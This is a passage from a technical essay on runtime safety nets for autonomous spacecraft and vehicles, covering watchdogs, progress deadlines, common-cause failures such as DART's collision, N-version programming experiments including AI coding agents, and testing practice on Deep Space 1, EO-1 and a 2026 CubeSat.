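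The short published accounts differ in their details. In his column *Crash and Burn*, Ganssle (2000) blames a sequencing error that opened the valves of four of the probe's 12 thrusters, though he says he could not obtain detailed information about the error. The accounts agree that a computer or software fault left propellant flowing, but only the Aerospace Corporation explains why the watchdog did not stop it.

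A freeze was foreseeable. The National Academies' *Mission Implementation*, a review of how the project worked, reports that Clementine launched before its team had written and tested all the software. The computer crashed many times during the mission, and the team was exhausted by the end of the lunar mapping. A watchdog that depended on such an unreliable computer was a poor safeguard.

Engineers on the asteroid probe NEAR learned from Clementine's failure and built their watchdog timer into the hardware. Ganssle notes that the review board's report on NEAR refers to a memo titled "How Clementine Really Failed and What NEAR can Learn". The Aerospace Corporation writes that NEAR's thrusters fired thousands of times after a similar computer crash, and that the timer cut off each firing. The crash is doubtful, because the review board traced the start of the trouble to a command missing from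 the abort script. A timer independent of the software would have been useful whether or not the computer crashed.

The timer limited each firing but not the total. Ganssle puts the total at some 7,900 seconds, so the 29 kg of propellant was lost at an average of about 3.7 grams per second. At that rate, a ten-minute cap on all firing after the abort would have limited the loss to about 2.2 kg. But such a cap could disable the thrusters while the probe still needed them to face the Sun, so it has to allow for the longest recovery that could still succeed.

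### Deadlines for progress

A progress check fails when an expected event has not happened by its deadline. For the Remote Agent, the flight software could have checked whether thrust had ended by time t and, if not, turned off the engine and aborted the experiment. This check works whether the cause is a deadlock, a wrong state estimate or a lost command, as long as the timer runs outside the experiment.

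It is hard to choose the deadline t for a program that makes its own schedule. The Remote Agent's plans were flexible, so start and finish times moved as activities ran early or late, and a new plan could move them by hours. A deadline based on the ground team's forecast could therefore cause false trips. Copying the deadline from the program's current plan would let it move with the plan, but would also copy any mistake in the plan.

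A limit on total thrust time avoids some of this. The flight software could have counted the engine's running time and stopped the engine shortly after the 12 hours that the program's goals allowed, without any information from the planner. But if the plan called for only three hours of thrust, a deadlock could add nine more before the software stopped the engine.

Engineers can also have each thread count the steps it completes, and have the program send a heartbeat only if the counts have risen recently. The monitor then has to tolerate the longest pause a healthy program might need. The Remote Agent took up to 90 minutes to compute a plan, and during a long period of thrust it might have no step to complete for hours. A single time limit that suited both would be too long to catch most deadlocks in time, so each activity needs its own limit.

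Such a check could cause a false trip. When the planner backtracked on the first morning, a monitor that compared its search with those on the testbed might have stopped it just as it was about to succeed.

The ground team could track progress on a display called ExecView, which marked planned activities as completed, under way or overdue and adjusted its forecasts as the plan shifted. But it could not handle missing telemetry, and during the flight it sometimes showed the plan's progress incorrectly. Most of the program's telemetry reported only changes, so one lost packet could make later ones misleading.

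### Keeping the program's information current

The lost engine message misled the Remote Agent in much the same way. The team knew that the program was vulnerable to lost messages, but had decided before the flight that periodic refreshes were beyond the experiment's scope.

If the flight software reports every change immediately and also resends all current values every ten seconds, the next resend corrects the error from a lost report within ten seconds. If one message in a thousand is lost, and the losses are independent, a report and the next resend are both lost about once in a million times. Resending adds message traffic and work for the processor.

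Refreshes stop if the connection fails, so each value needs a time stamp, and the program should treat a value as unknown once it is too old. Fresh data does not help if the software rejects it, as Hitomi's software did with the star tracker's correct readings.

The flight software could also check the experiment's state estimates against its own data. The Remote Agent would regularly report its estimate of the engine's state, and the flight software would abort the experiment if the two disagreed for more than a few seconds. This check would probably have caught the error on 21 May. It would also have ended a run that went on to meet all its remaining objectives, so requesting a correction to the value might be a better first response than aborting.

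### Predicting poor performance

A neural network has no list of planned steps for a monitor to check off. Hobbs and colleagues tested another approach, a watchdog called BetterNet that uses the network's internal activity to estimate how well the network is likely to perform. Engineers first run the controller many times in simulation, then fit a statistical model that relates the values inside the network to a measure of success they have chosen. A separate outlier score shows whether the current situation differs from those used to fit the model. If it does, the estimate is less reliable.

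The watchdog was evaluated on data from a small satellite in orbit. The network chose where to point a sensor, which had to stay within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. The watchdog estimated the probability of meeting both requirements. Its estimate began to fall clearly at about 900 seconds, and the satellite stopped meeting the pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds. The outlier score stayed low throughout.

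The controller was not malfunctioning. The Sun was approaching the target direction, and the network correctly turned the sensor away. The warning came almost six minutes ahead, which would give a safety net plenty of time to act, but aborting at 900 seconds would have stopped the controller just before it made this turn. The watchdog had predicted a missed requirement, which can have causes other than a bad controller.

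Operators can use simple geometry to predict when some of these conflicts will occur. A sensor within 30 degrees of the target can be at most 30 degrees farther from the Sun than the target, so no controller can meet both requirements if the Sun is less than 15 degrees from the target. A learned watchdog is more useful where no such formula exists, such as when a network performs badly in an unusual combination of rotation and starting attitude.

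One case cannot show how often BetterNet would raise false alarms or miss a real decline. The watchdog learned from simulation, so it may fail to recognise poor performance caused by something the simulation left out. The outlier score is meant to reveal such cases, but this flight did not test it on one. Until there is more evidence, it seems better to use the prediction to alert operators or prepare a fallback than to let it abort a trial by itself.

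### Checking commands against the mission

A checker can detect some harmful decisions from the command itself if it is given the mission's purpose. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) tested this in a driving simulator. Each car had to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and reach its goal on a limited fuel budget. The researchers then inserted faulty commands that made the car skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted area or waste fuel, often without any risk of a collision.

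The checker predicts several steps ahead how a command will affect the car and the mission. If the car would become unsafe or the mission impossible to complete, it rejects the command and hands control to a fallback that slows the car and keeps it in its lane. The table compares the checker with three alternatives, each over 108 simulated runs.

| Check | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Fallbacks per run |
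|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Predicts vehicle safety only | 48% | 0% | 2.8 |
| Checks the mission's present state | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
| Predicts vehicle safety and the mission | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

The monitor that predicted only vehicle safety detected none of the mission faults, because its rules did not refer to the mission. Checking the mission's present state detected many of them but did not raise the completion rate, because by then the car could often no longer recover. The predictive checker had a similar problem when it looked only one or two steps ahead. With that short a lookahead, the car completed just over half the missions and used the fallback about 15 times per run, compared with about five when the checker looked four steps ahead.

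Looking ahead also made the checker reject some good commands. In runs without inserted faults, it rejected between 1% and 11% of them, depending on how far ahead it looked. These figures are rough because, judging from the published percentages, each setting seems to have had only six runs.

The checker still failed in 30 of the 108 runs with faults. The fallback had acted in all 30, and 24 involved a failure of basic driving safety. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the fallback was the main weakness. Slowing down and keeping to the lane may avoid a crash, but does not return the car to a missed checkpoint. Detection was also late or absent in nine of these runs, so a better fallback alone would not have been enough for all of them.

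The study inserted only the kinds of fault the checker was built to find, and the mission's rules were easy to write down. A science mission's goals can be harder to state. A checker that required every scheduled image would have stopped EO-1's planner from replacing an image of Stromboli with a second one of Erebus, even though the purpose of the experiment was to react to discoveries like the one at Erebus.

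## Faults shared by the controller and its net

A monitor with a sound rule can still fail to detect a danger if it uses the same wrong information as the controller. In April 2005, NASA's DART spacecraft ran into the satellite it was approaching because its collision-avoidance function used the same faulty navigation data as its guidance system. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats both a system and the safeguard meant to catch its errors. A safeguard adds the most protection when its failures are independent of the controller's.

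### What a controller and its net can share

The simplest case is a shared sensor. If a gyroscope sticks at zero as the controller starts to turn the satellite, the controller keeps speeding up the wheels because it measures no rotation. A rotation monitor that reads the same gyroscope also measures none, so it does not trip.

Flight software usually combines readings from several sensors to estimate the vehicle's position, speed or attitude. If the controller and its safety net use the same estimate, an error in it can mislead both, even when every sensor works. Hitomi's star tracker was measuring the true attitude when the software rejected its readings. If the two programs share a processor, they can both stop at once. On Clementine, the watchdog could not run because the computer had frozen.

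Other common causes arise before the flight. If an operations document gives too high a limit, the planner and the monitor may both enforce it. If a simulator leaves out an effect that occurs in orbit, engineers may tune the controller and set the monitor's trip level without allowing for it. Shared assumptions like these are harder to find than a shared sensor or processor, which appears on a wiring diagram.

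Operators can also introduce a shared fault during a mission. On Mars Global Surveyor, one misdirected upload corrupted data for both normal operation and contingency mode.

### How DART lost track of its target

DART (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology) was supposed to approach MUBLCOM, an older satellite that still worked, and manoeuvre around it without help from the ground. It followed a pre-programmed sequence and had no means of receiving commands. DART collided with MUBLCOM. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, the public summary of the investigation board's findings, traces the collision to an error in measured velocity.

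At long range, DART calculated its position and speed relative to MUBLCOM from GPS receivers on both spacecraft. At closer range, a laser sensor was to take over, measuring only MUBLCOM's direction between 500 and 200 metres, and also its distance and orientation within 200 metres.

The navigation software compared its predictions with new measurements. If the two differed too much, it discarded its estimates and restarted from the primary GPS receiver's data. That receiver's velocity was wrong by about 0.6 m/s because of a known bug, for which the team had never installed the fix. Every restart therefore brought the error back, the predictions drifted away from the measurements, and the software restarted about three minutes later.

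Whether such a cycle ends depends on the gain, the weight the software gives to measurements over its own predictions. In a simplified version, the software predicts position using a velocity that is wrong by b. Every Δt seconds, it moves its estimate towards the measured position by a fraction K of the difference between the two. That difference then settles at

bΔt/K

With b = 0.6 m/s and one correction per second, the difference settles at 6 metres if K is 0.1, and at 60 metres if K is 0.01. If the software restarts when the difference reaches 30 metres, it will restart repeatedly with the lower gain but not with the higher one.

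DART's developers had lowered the gain shortly before launch and had not tested the change properly. The board found that the original gain would have stopped the cycle.

DART's guidance system kept firing the thrusters to correct errors that existed only in its data. Ground controllers saw that the spacecraft was using far too much fuel but could not intervene.

DART also failed to start measuring distance with the laser when it should have. The software was to make this change when the spacecraft passed through an imaginary sphere, 6.3 metres in radius, 200 metres behind MUBLCOM, but DART missed the sphere by less than two metres. The laser sensor still gave it accurate directions, which made matters worse because the guidance system could now aim straight at MUBLCOM without knowing how far away it was.

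The collision-avoidance function activated 1 minute and 23 seconds before the impact. DART was approaching MUBLCOM at 1.5 m/s when they collided, but its navigation software calculated that it was 130 metres away and retreating at 0.3 m/s. Both spacecraft survived. DART began its planned departure 3 minutes and 49 seconds later, after its software wrongly calculated that the fuel was almost gone, when about 30% remained.

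### Why collision avoidance did not help

According to NASA, the collision-avoidance logic depended on "the same navigational data source as the guidance system". It therefore had no separate measurement of the distance to MUBLCOM or of how fast that distance was shrinking. The function did activate, but it could not respond effectively because, according to the shared position and speed calculations, the spacecraft was already retreating and did not need to brake.

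There was probably enough time to respond correctly. At the final closing speed, 83 seconds corresponds to about 125 metres. Stopping within that distance takes a deceleration of 0.009 m/s², less than a thousandth of Earth's gravitational acceleration.

A separate sensor adds little protection if suspect data determines when the software may use it. DART carried a laser sensor that could have supplied the missing distance, but the software would use its distance measurements only after the navigation data placed DART inside the sphere. The navigation error therefore kept the software from using them.

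The preflight simulations also missed the velocity error, because their model of the GPS receiver assumed that it measured velocity perfectly. A change to the restart logic had brought the measured velocity into the navigation calculations, but most of the team did not know this. The people who tested and modelled the receiver therefore saw no need to correct the error or include it in the simulation. As a result, the simulator could not have shown how the error would affect guidance or collision avoidance.

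The team's failure analysis considered the complete loss of navigation components but not a partial loss of accuracy. This omission is important for common-cause failures because software can easily detect a receiver that sends nothing, but a receiver that is wrong by 0.6 m/s sends believable values to every program that uses it. The navigation requirements allowed errors of up to 2 m/s, but the design could not cope with errors that large.

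The board recommended that future spacecraft of this kind have collision-avoidance sensing that is completely independent of the primary navigation sensors. It also wanted engineers to check simulators as rigorously as the flight software tested on them.

### Agreement between layers on EO-1

On EO-1, the safety layers shared rules and simulators, and no damage resulted. The *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* lists "triple redundant safety checks" among the reasons the experiment's risk was acceptable. The planner CASPER, the executive SCL and the flight software all checked for hazards, but some of their rules came from one another. CASPER's model drew on the list of fault protection monitors, and some of SCL's checks came from CASPER's model.

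An omission or a wrong limit in the monitor list could therefore be carried into the planner's model. Suppose the documents allowed the Hyperion camera to run for 19 minutes, but it could safely run for only 17. If CASPER scheduled 18 minutes, neither SCL nor a fault protection timer set from the same figure would stop it. Agreement among the three would show only that the team had copied the limit consistently.

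The ground tests had a similar weakness. They checked that CASPER's plans agreed with its own model and SCL's rules, and that SCL's commands satisfied the spacecraft's constraints, but they used a software simulator in place of the flight software and hardware. Tran and colleagues write that the mission had no high-fidelity testbed and that the simulators made "several incorrect assumptions" about the spacecraft. Model errors were the most common type of in-flight anomaly, and testing had missed many of them. One missed error was the transceiver rule that blocked a transmission in July 2004, which repeated tests on the same simulator would not have exposed.

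The team did have some independent evidence. They replayed telemetry from real EO-1 observations into a ground copy of the software and compared the results, and staff from several areas of operations reviewed the differences. Real telemetry does not contain a simulator's errors, but it covers only what the satellite has already done.

Learned controllers raise the same problem. Hobbs and colleagues fitted their BetterNet watchdog to results from a medium-fidelity simulation that they also used to test the network it monitored. When they moved the network to a flight processor, the same simulation software calculated the satellite's motion. An error in that calculation could have made the controller look better than it was and the watchdog overconfident. After the flight, the team reran the ground tests with the satellite's actual starting conditions. The simulated attitude was usually within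 five degrees of the flight data, so the shared model seems to have been good enough for that trial, though the team could check this only with measurements from orbit.

### An experiment on separate programmers

Developers can try to avoid shared mistakes by having a different team write the monitor. The best-known test of this idea concerns N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately. A computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. Predictions of very high reliability assumed that the versions would fail independently.

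Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs for the same task fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could not discuss the task with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a well-tested reference program.

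The programs were individually good. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. To find how often failures should coincide by chance, let pᵢ be the failure rate of program i. The probability that no program fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇)

If P₀ is the probability that no program fails and P₁ the probability that exactly one fails, the probability that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. If the programs failed independently, the measured failure rates would give about 127 such inputs in a million. The actual number was 1,255, roughly ten times as many, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed together. The total is about 100 standard deviations above the expected number, while Knight and Leveson's threshold for rejecting independence at their chosen confidence level was 2.33.

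Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. Others checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification, whose ambiguities an earlier experiment had already exposed.

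Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), disputed the result with several of his former students. They called the programming process casual, the testing inadequate and the task too small. In their own experiment with six programs, only two of the 82 faults removed before acceptance were identical.

Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults does not test independence. They found no test of independence in the published UCLA work. A NASA-led study they cited, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, also rejected independence, using 20 programs from four universities and a development method close to UCLA's. Knight and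 Leveson had a much stronger case on the statistical question.

Another of the critics' objections is stronger when applied to a safety net. They argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the failed programs make similar errors. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no majority has also failed, since its purpose is to keep providing service. That is true of a program that must keep running, but an experiment with a safe fallback can abort whenever two programs disagree. The Airbus A310's flap control similarly ran two programs in parallel and disconnected if their outputs differed too much. For such a net, a count of coincident failures can overstate the danger, because two different wrong answers still cause an abort. But if the output is a single yes or no, two wrong answers always match.

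All 27 programs in the experiment did the same job, whereas most safety nets do a different job from the controller. A temperature monitor and a planner, for example, have little code in common and fewer ways to share a fault. The result applies most directly where the net repeats the controller's own calculation.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. They varied the AI model, the tool that ran it and the programming language. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance test.

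| | Students, 1986 | AI coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if independent | about 127 | 115 |
| Average failures per million inputs, one program | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures per million inputs, three programs voting | about 40 | 131 |

Voting helped both groups, so redundancy can be worthwhile even when failures are not independent. It helped the AI programs less, probably because many of them failed on the same inputs, even when written in different languages. Their most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

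In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested voting among three or five LLM-written programs on 224 programming problems. Voting achieved less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when one model had written all the programs. A team that uses the same AI model to write a controller and its monitor should therefore not treat them as independent.

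### Removing shared causes

A separate sensor is the most direct remedy for a case like DART's, but it adds mass, power use and calibration work, and it can cause more false trips. A second sensor of the same type protects against random breakdowns but may share a design error. In DART's case, another GPS receiver with the same bug would have reported the same wrong velocity. Engineers must also decide what happens when two sensors disagree. If the vehicle has a safe fallback, the net can abort when either sensor indicates danger. The choice is harder near another spacecraft, because the escape manoeuvre has its own risks.

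Measuring a physically different quantity can protect against design errors as well. EO-1 limited both Hyperion's running time and its temperature. The time limit would still work if the thermometer stuck, as would the temperature limit if the time limit were wrong. Likewise, InnoCube's wheel-speed caps and 15-minute limit do not use gyroscope readings, so they still restrict a spin that a faulty gyroscope hides. These indirect limits are cruder. For example, a time limit that is safe for a camera that starts warm will end many harmless observations early. The time and temperature limits may also come from the same thermal analysis, so an error there would affect both.

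A safety net with simpler logic often needs less data, so there are fewer inputs it could share with the controller. SCL's ban on turning with open instrument covers did not use the calculated attitude, so an error in that value could not affect it, but the ban also blocked some harmless turns. A simple rule still fails if the one value it needs is wrong. DART's collision-avoidance rule would have failed with the distance it received, however simple it was.

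A separate team is more expensive, and its benefit depends on the information it is given. EO-1's separately written checking program, for example, still depended on the same safety reviews as the planner. A project needs a second specification to guard against errors in the first. Knight and Leveson describe a project that prepared two independent formal specifications and compared them mathematically before programming continued. In another project, one person wrote all three specifications in different languages, so they were independent only in form. Writing two specifications for an entire planner would take a lot of work, but a monitor with a dozen limits is small enough for a second group to derive each limit from the hardware data.

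Before paying for any of this, engineers can trace each of a monitor's inputs to its origin and look for any single value that, if wrong, could both cause the harm and hide it from the monitor. On DART, the calculated distance and speed were such values. Engineers can then add errors to those values on the testbed, including small, believable ones. A 0.6 m/s error in DART's simulated GPS velocity, with the final gain setting, would probably have started the cycle of restarts on the ground. The method is cheap, but it finds only the errors that somebody thinks to try, and DART's team believed that the software did not use the GPS velocity.

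## What the net allowed testers to leave untested

Trying out errors takes testbed time, which is scarcest on the most realistic testbeds. Deep Space 1 had two testbeds that used spare flight hardware, Hotbench and the DS1 Testbed. They were overbooked, hard to configure, and unable to run faster than real time. The Remote Agent team completed ten tests in four weeks on Hotbench. At that rate, one pass through the roughly 570 tests the team ran on cheaper machines would have taken more than four years.

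Because one command could switch the Remote Agent off, the team saw only two dangers to the spacecraft: excessive resource use and improper commands. It reserved the best testbeds for testing these and for the runs it planned to fly. Most other errors, such as a failure to find a plan, threatened only the experiment, so the team looked for them on faster, less realistic machines.

### The Remote Agent's test pyramid

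Nayak and colleagues call this approach a pyramid, with many varied tests at the bottom and a few realistic ones at the top. The table shows the formal tests that Bernard and colleagues list for each testbed.

| Testbed | Equipment | Processor speed compared with flight | Tests | Software releases tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNIX workstations | Team's own simulator | 35 times | 269 (planner only) | 6 |
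| Babybed | Team's own simulators | 7 times | more than 300 | 6 |
| Papabed | Flight-type processor, project's simulators | same | 10 | 1 |
| Hotbench | Flight-type processor, spare flight hardware | same | 10 | 2 |
| DS1 Testbed | Flight-type processor, spare flight hardware | same | 2 | 1 |

Four engineers working half-time made about 3,400 runs in six months, counting repeats. Only 32 of those runs used the project's own simulators or flight hardware.

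The planner was easy to test on a workstation because it takes a starting state and a list of goals, returns a plan, and hardly depends on the real-time operating system. On Babybed, the team repeated some of the workstation tests to confirm that the planner gave the same results. It also ran 110 tests of fault diagnosis and 20 of the modules working together. The simulators could skip idle time, which cut a six-day scenario to less than an hour. An automated tool ran tests overnight and saved the logs, so a full set took about a week, though analysing the results then took people a lot of time.

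The team expected these results to hold in flight because the Remote Agent exchanged the same kinds of message with the flight software on every testbed. A better testbed only made the replies more realistic. If the Remote Agent responded correctly on Babybed to a report of a stuck valve, it should do the same on the spacecraft. This reasoning is sound for the content of a message but weaker for when it arrives or how long an action takes, both of which later caused trouble.

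On Papabed, the team tested six fault scenarios that were especially likely or could do the most damage to the experiment, and found no bugs. Bernard and colleagues think testing on Babybed had already exposed the bugs. Developers had also been using Papabed since November 1998 to get the program working with the real flight software, and they fixed many faults without formally reporting them. The table therefore understates how much the team learned from the more realistic machines.

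Published bug counts differ widely. Nayak and colleagues report more than 800 in six months, while Havelund and colleagues give 100 to 200 in 18 months. The project's database contains 580 problem reports from two years, including some requests and reminders. The sources probably counted different things, but Havelund and colleagues agree that the cheap testbeds exposed most of the problems.

The pyramid left a safety gap because the engineers reviewed commands only for the planned scenarios, including their simulated faults. If an unexpected fault had made the program replan at an unusual moment, it could have sent a series of commands that no engineer had read. The spacecraft would then have depended on fault protection to catch a dangerous series.

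### Testing 88 start times out of 172,800

Until March 1999, the team built its tests around a 12-hour and a six-day scenario. The Deep Space 1 project then limited engine thrust to about 12 hours and ruled that the experiment must not switch off the camera, because of concerns about temperature. The team wrote a two-day scenario to meet these conditions.

The shorter schedule had less slack between activities, so the planner had to undo and revise its choices more often, and it sometimes ran out of time before it found a plan. The testers had also assumed that turns took at most 20 minutes, but some took more than an hour. In most of these cases the planner was working as designed, but the testers had not tried such tight schedules.

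The method for choosing test cases was also weak because it only ensured that every pair of parameter values appeared together in some test. One planning failure depended on three values: the time needed to start the engine, the time until the next session of asteroid photographs, and the length of the turn between them. If each had five possible values, 25 tests could cover every pair but would include only 25 of the 125 possible combinations of three, so the chance of including any particular combination would be one in five.

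It was too late to repeat the whole programme for the new scenario, so the team concentrated on when the Remote Agent might need a new plan. This could happen at any of the 172,800 seconds in the two days. The team used its knowledge of the planner's model to identify 25 times at which the structure of the plan would change, for example because an activity no longer fitted. It then tested 88 start times at, near or between these boundaries, about one in 2,000 of the possible times.

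These tests revealed two new bugs. The team also calculated that the planner would find no plan for about 0.5% of start times, or roughly 14 minutes spread over the two days. The team accepted this risk and prepared a procedure for continuing the experiment if the planner failed in this way.

Accepting the 0.5% was reasonable because the spacecraft could wait in standby while people dealt with the problem. It would have been much harder to justify if the planner had been the only program able to keep the solar panels facing the Sun. The calculation was less certain than a test of every start time, because it relied on the team having found all the boundaries by hand.

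### A known bug or a little-tested fix

From January 1999, developers needed approval from a board of senior team members to fix a bug. They had to show the board the exact lines they wanted to change, and it voted on each request. The board rejected 18 of the 66 requests, including eight of the last 20 and six of the last ten.

The board became stricter because each fix changed a program that had already been through several rounds of testing, and there was less and less time to repeat them. It often preferred to fly with the bug and restrict the scenario so that the bug would not occur. Developers can sometimes plan around a known bug, but not around one that a fix has introduced without their knowledge.

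EO-1's record supports this caution. The *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* notes that anomalies were generally more frequent after new versions of the experiment's software began running on board. This shows that changes carry their own risk, but not that the new versions were worse overall, since they also added functions and corrected old faults.

The Deep Space 1 project faced the same choice after the deadlock stopped the Remote Agent's first run. The team tested both a patch and a new six-hour scenario on Papabed overnight, in about ten hours. Both were equally new, but the project approved the scenario, which gave the existing program a different set of goals, and rejected the patch, which changed code that the program used whenever it carried out a plan.

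The safety net would have limited the harm from either choice. This let the project choose mainly by which version was more likely to complete the experiment, but it cannot by itself explain why the project preferred the old code. If the deadlock returned, controllers could stop the program again and use the team's contingency procedure.

The lack of deadlocks on the ground gave the project less reason than it thought to consider a second one very unlikely. The program had run through more than 300 hours of system tests without a deadlock, then deadlocked within its first day in flight, so the timing on board may have differed from that on the testbeds. The six-hour run finished without another deadlock, but one successful run cannot show that the risk was that low.

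Bernard and colleagues see the quick approval of the new scenario as a sign of the project's confidence in the Remote Agent. Confidence in the stop command, which controllers had used successfully the day before, may have been just as important.

### Why thousands of runs missed the deadlock

The Remote Agent combined general-purpose engines with models of Deep Space 1. The engines used the models to plan, carry out plans and diagnose faults. The team chose its tests mainly to check the models, and these tests also exercised the engines.

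This was a sensible use of limited time for engine code that had worked for years with different models. Fewer than 10% of the planner's problem reports concerned its engine, and the last dates from September 1998. But some of the code that carried out plans, including the part that deadlocked, was newer. Bernard and colleagues concluded that they should have thoroughly tested the engines themselves.

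Even many more tests of the same kind could have missed the deadlock. A tester can set the spacecraft's starting state, goals and faults, but normally can't control when the processor switches between threads. Two threads with ten steps each can run in 184,756 different orders. The deadlock required a switch in the brief interval between one thread's checking for new events and its going to sleep. Repeating a test might not have produced that order, and the testers couldn't tell which orders they had covered.

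The pyramid probably made this harder, because most of the tests ran on the machines whose timing was least like the spacecraft's. According to their validation report, EO-1's testers knew that many of the software's behaviours appeared only with the flight operating system, compiler and timing, so they used workstations only to test the model and moved to slower, more realistic machines for precise timing.

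### Checking every order of events

A model checker takes a simplified description of a program and explores every state the program can reach, whatever order its threads run in, so it does not depend on lucky timing. This is often feasible because many orders lead to the same state. In the example with two ten-step threads, the 184,756 orders pass through only 121 combinations of positions. The values of the program's variables multiply that number, so the description has to leave out most of the detail.

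In April and May 1997, two years before the flight, Havelund and colleagues used the SPIN model checker on part of the Remote Agent's executive, the module that carried out plans. They examined how tasks reserved the conditions they needed. For example, a task that needed the camera on would lock that condition so that no other task could turn the camera off.

The verification team reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp to a 500-line model and checked it against two rules. A task had to release all its locks before it ended, and if a locked condition failed, every task that relied on it had to end. Building the model took 12 person-weeks, and checking it took about one more. Each check took the computer at most 20 seconds, even when it explored 200,000 states.

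The analysis found five errors. One broke the first rule because a task could end with its lock still in place if a condition failed just as the task was releasing the lock. Three broke the second rule, including the missed wake-up that later reappeared elsewhere and caused the deadlock. The fifth only made the program do some work twice. The developers acknowledged that testing would probably not have found these errors.

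The analysis could not have caught the deadlock that occurred in flight, because developers wrote the faulty code after the analysis had ended. Havelund and colleagues were evaluating the method, and they were neither asked nor equipped to check the whole executive. After the mistake was identified in 1997, reviewers might have prevented the deadlock with less work by looking for the same pattern in all new code that checked for events before going to sleep.

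Havelund and colleagues tried again after the deadlock. On Friday 21 May 1999, the Remote Agent team gave them the executive's source code without saying where the error was. One group read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. A second group, which did not know what the first suspected, wrote a small model of the critical part in Java. By Sunday morning the model checker had found the deadlock.

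This is impressive, but both groups already knew that the failure involved communication between two processes, and members of both recognised the pattern from 1997. People found the likely error by reading the code, and the model checker then proved that it could cause a deadlock. Someone checking the entire program before the flight would have had no such hints and far more code to simplify. Havelund and colleagues also simplified the code informally in 1997, so their model may have left out some errors.

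Testing the RAX manager and its handling of the abort message would have done the most for the spacecraft's safety, because an undiscovered timing error there could have prevented controllers from ending the experiment. A similar error in the executive could have ended the experiment.

### EO-1's stages of autonomy

EO-1's team could not test every case either. It listed 38 parameters, such as the state of an instrument cover or the start of a ground contact. Even two values for each would give about 275 billion combinations. The team had two months for testing and expected to fit in about 2,400 two-hour runs of generated cases. It planned about 150 tests that changed one parameter at a time, fewer than 100 that covered pairs, and random variations around normal operations. Cichy and colleagues describe the validation as mainly informal.

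The team then introduced the software in stages, which the validation report lists among the measures that reduced risk to the satellite. In January 2004, the software planned images, took them and sent them to the ground. Between 17 March and 14 May, it also analysed images on board and used the results to choose further targets or decide which data to keep. The team tested each of these functions five times. The software became EO-1's full-time control system only in January 2005.

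In the first tests of its ability to discard cloudy images, the software deleted nothing. The plan contained a dummy step in place of the deletion, and the satellite sent down both the image and the decision so that people could check whether the software had identified the clouds correctly. A mistake at this stage did no harm, while an actual deletion would also have destroyed the evidence needed to recognise the mistake.

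About a week before each test, the team agreed on a scenario and ran it several times on the ground-based flight testbed, checking that the commands were safe and on time. In the hours before the test, the autonomy software ran idle on the satellite while the satellite took several images using ordinary timed commands. Afterwards, the team compared the flight records with those from the testbed and investigated every difference.

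These comparisons revealed timing errors in the model that the ground tests could not. The testbed had no real instruments, so the team learned only in flight that instrument commands took effect several seconds late, a serious delay for an image that takes eight seconds. Before the flights, the team had also had to guess how long the image analysis would take on the satellite's processor. It corrected both errors.

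EO-1 was also a good candidate for this kind of testing because, according to Chien and colleagues, it had completed its primary mission by January 2002. Over the whole mission it had collected more than 5,000 observations, while success required only 1,000. Losing it would still have been serious, since the mission had cost over $100 million and an accident could have set back the use of autonomy on other spacecraft.

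The stages eventually led to the software running the satellite full-time, which the team had not planned. According to the validation report, this was why the software had not gone through the full set of tests usual for operational software. The report argues that operations and further testing had since made it equally mature. More than 3,000 images are good evidence that the software handled routine work, but weaker evidence that it could handle rare combinations the original tests had skipped. When a trial becomes permanent, its team should reconsider every test it left out because the trial was short and closely watched.

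### Ten processor tests on a 2026 CubeSat

In 2026, Hobbs and colleagues reported a small-satellite trial in which a neural network pointed a sensor while avoiding the Sun. Its preflight tests also became fewer as they became more realistic. The team ran thousands of simulations based on textbook physics, ten tests with the network running on the type of processor the spacecraft used, and eight that also included a copy of the spacecraft's attitude control board. In all of these tests, the network's commands affected what it encountered next.

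The simple simulations let the team search for difficult cases and improve the network quickly, but the ten processor tests exposed two problems that the simulations had missed. The network sent new directions too often for the satellite to settle between turns, and the calculation that produced the pointing commands contained an error. A few realistic tests can therefore be valuable even after thousands of simpler ones.

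Hobbs and colleagues recommend that future missions use hardware tests mainly for high-risk scenarios and final designs. Their own hardware tests did not yet include deliberate sensor or actuator faults. The flight results closely matched the ground tests in normal operation, but this does not show how the network would have behaved with, for example, a failing reaction wheel.

A team could justify leaving out such tests by showing that its safety net would handle the fault. Hobbs and colleagues left the analysis of the guardrails to later work, so readers cannot judge whether the guardrails would have made up for the missing fault tests. The network's ability to do harm was limited because it only chose directions, while conventional software turned the satellite. However, a wrong direction could still have exposed the sensor to the Sun.

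## How much testing a safety net can replace

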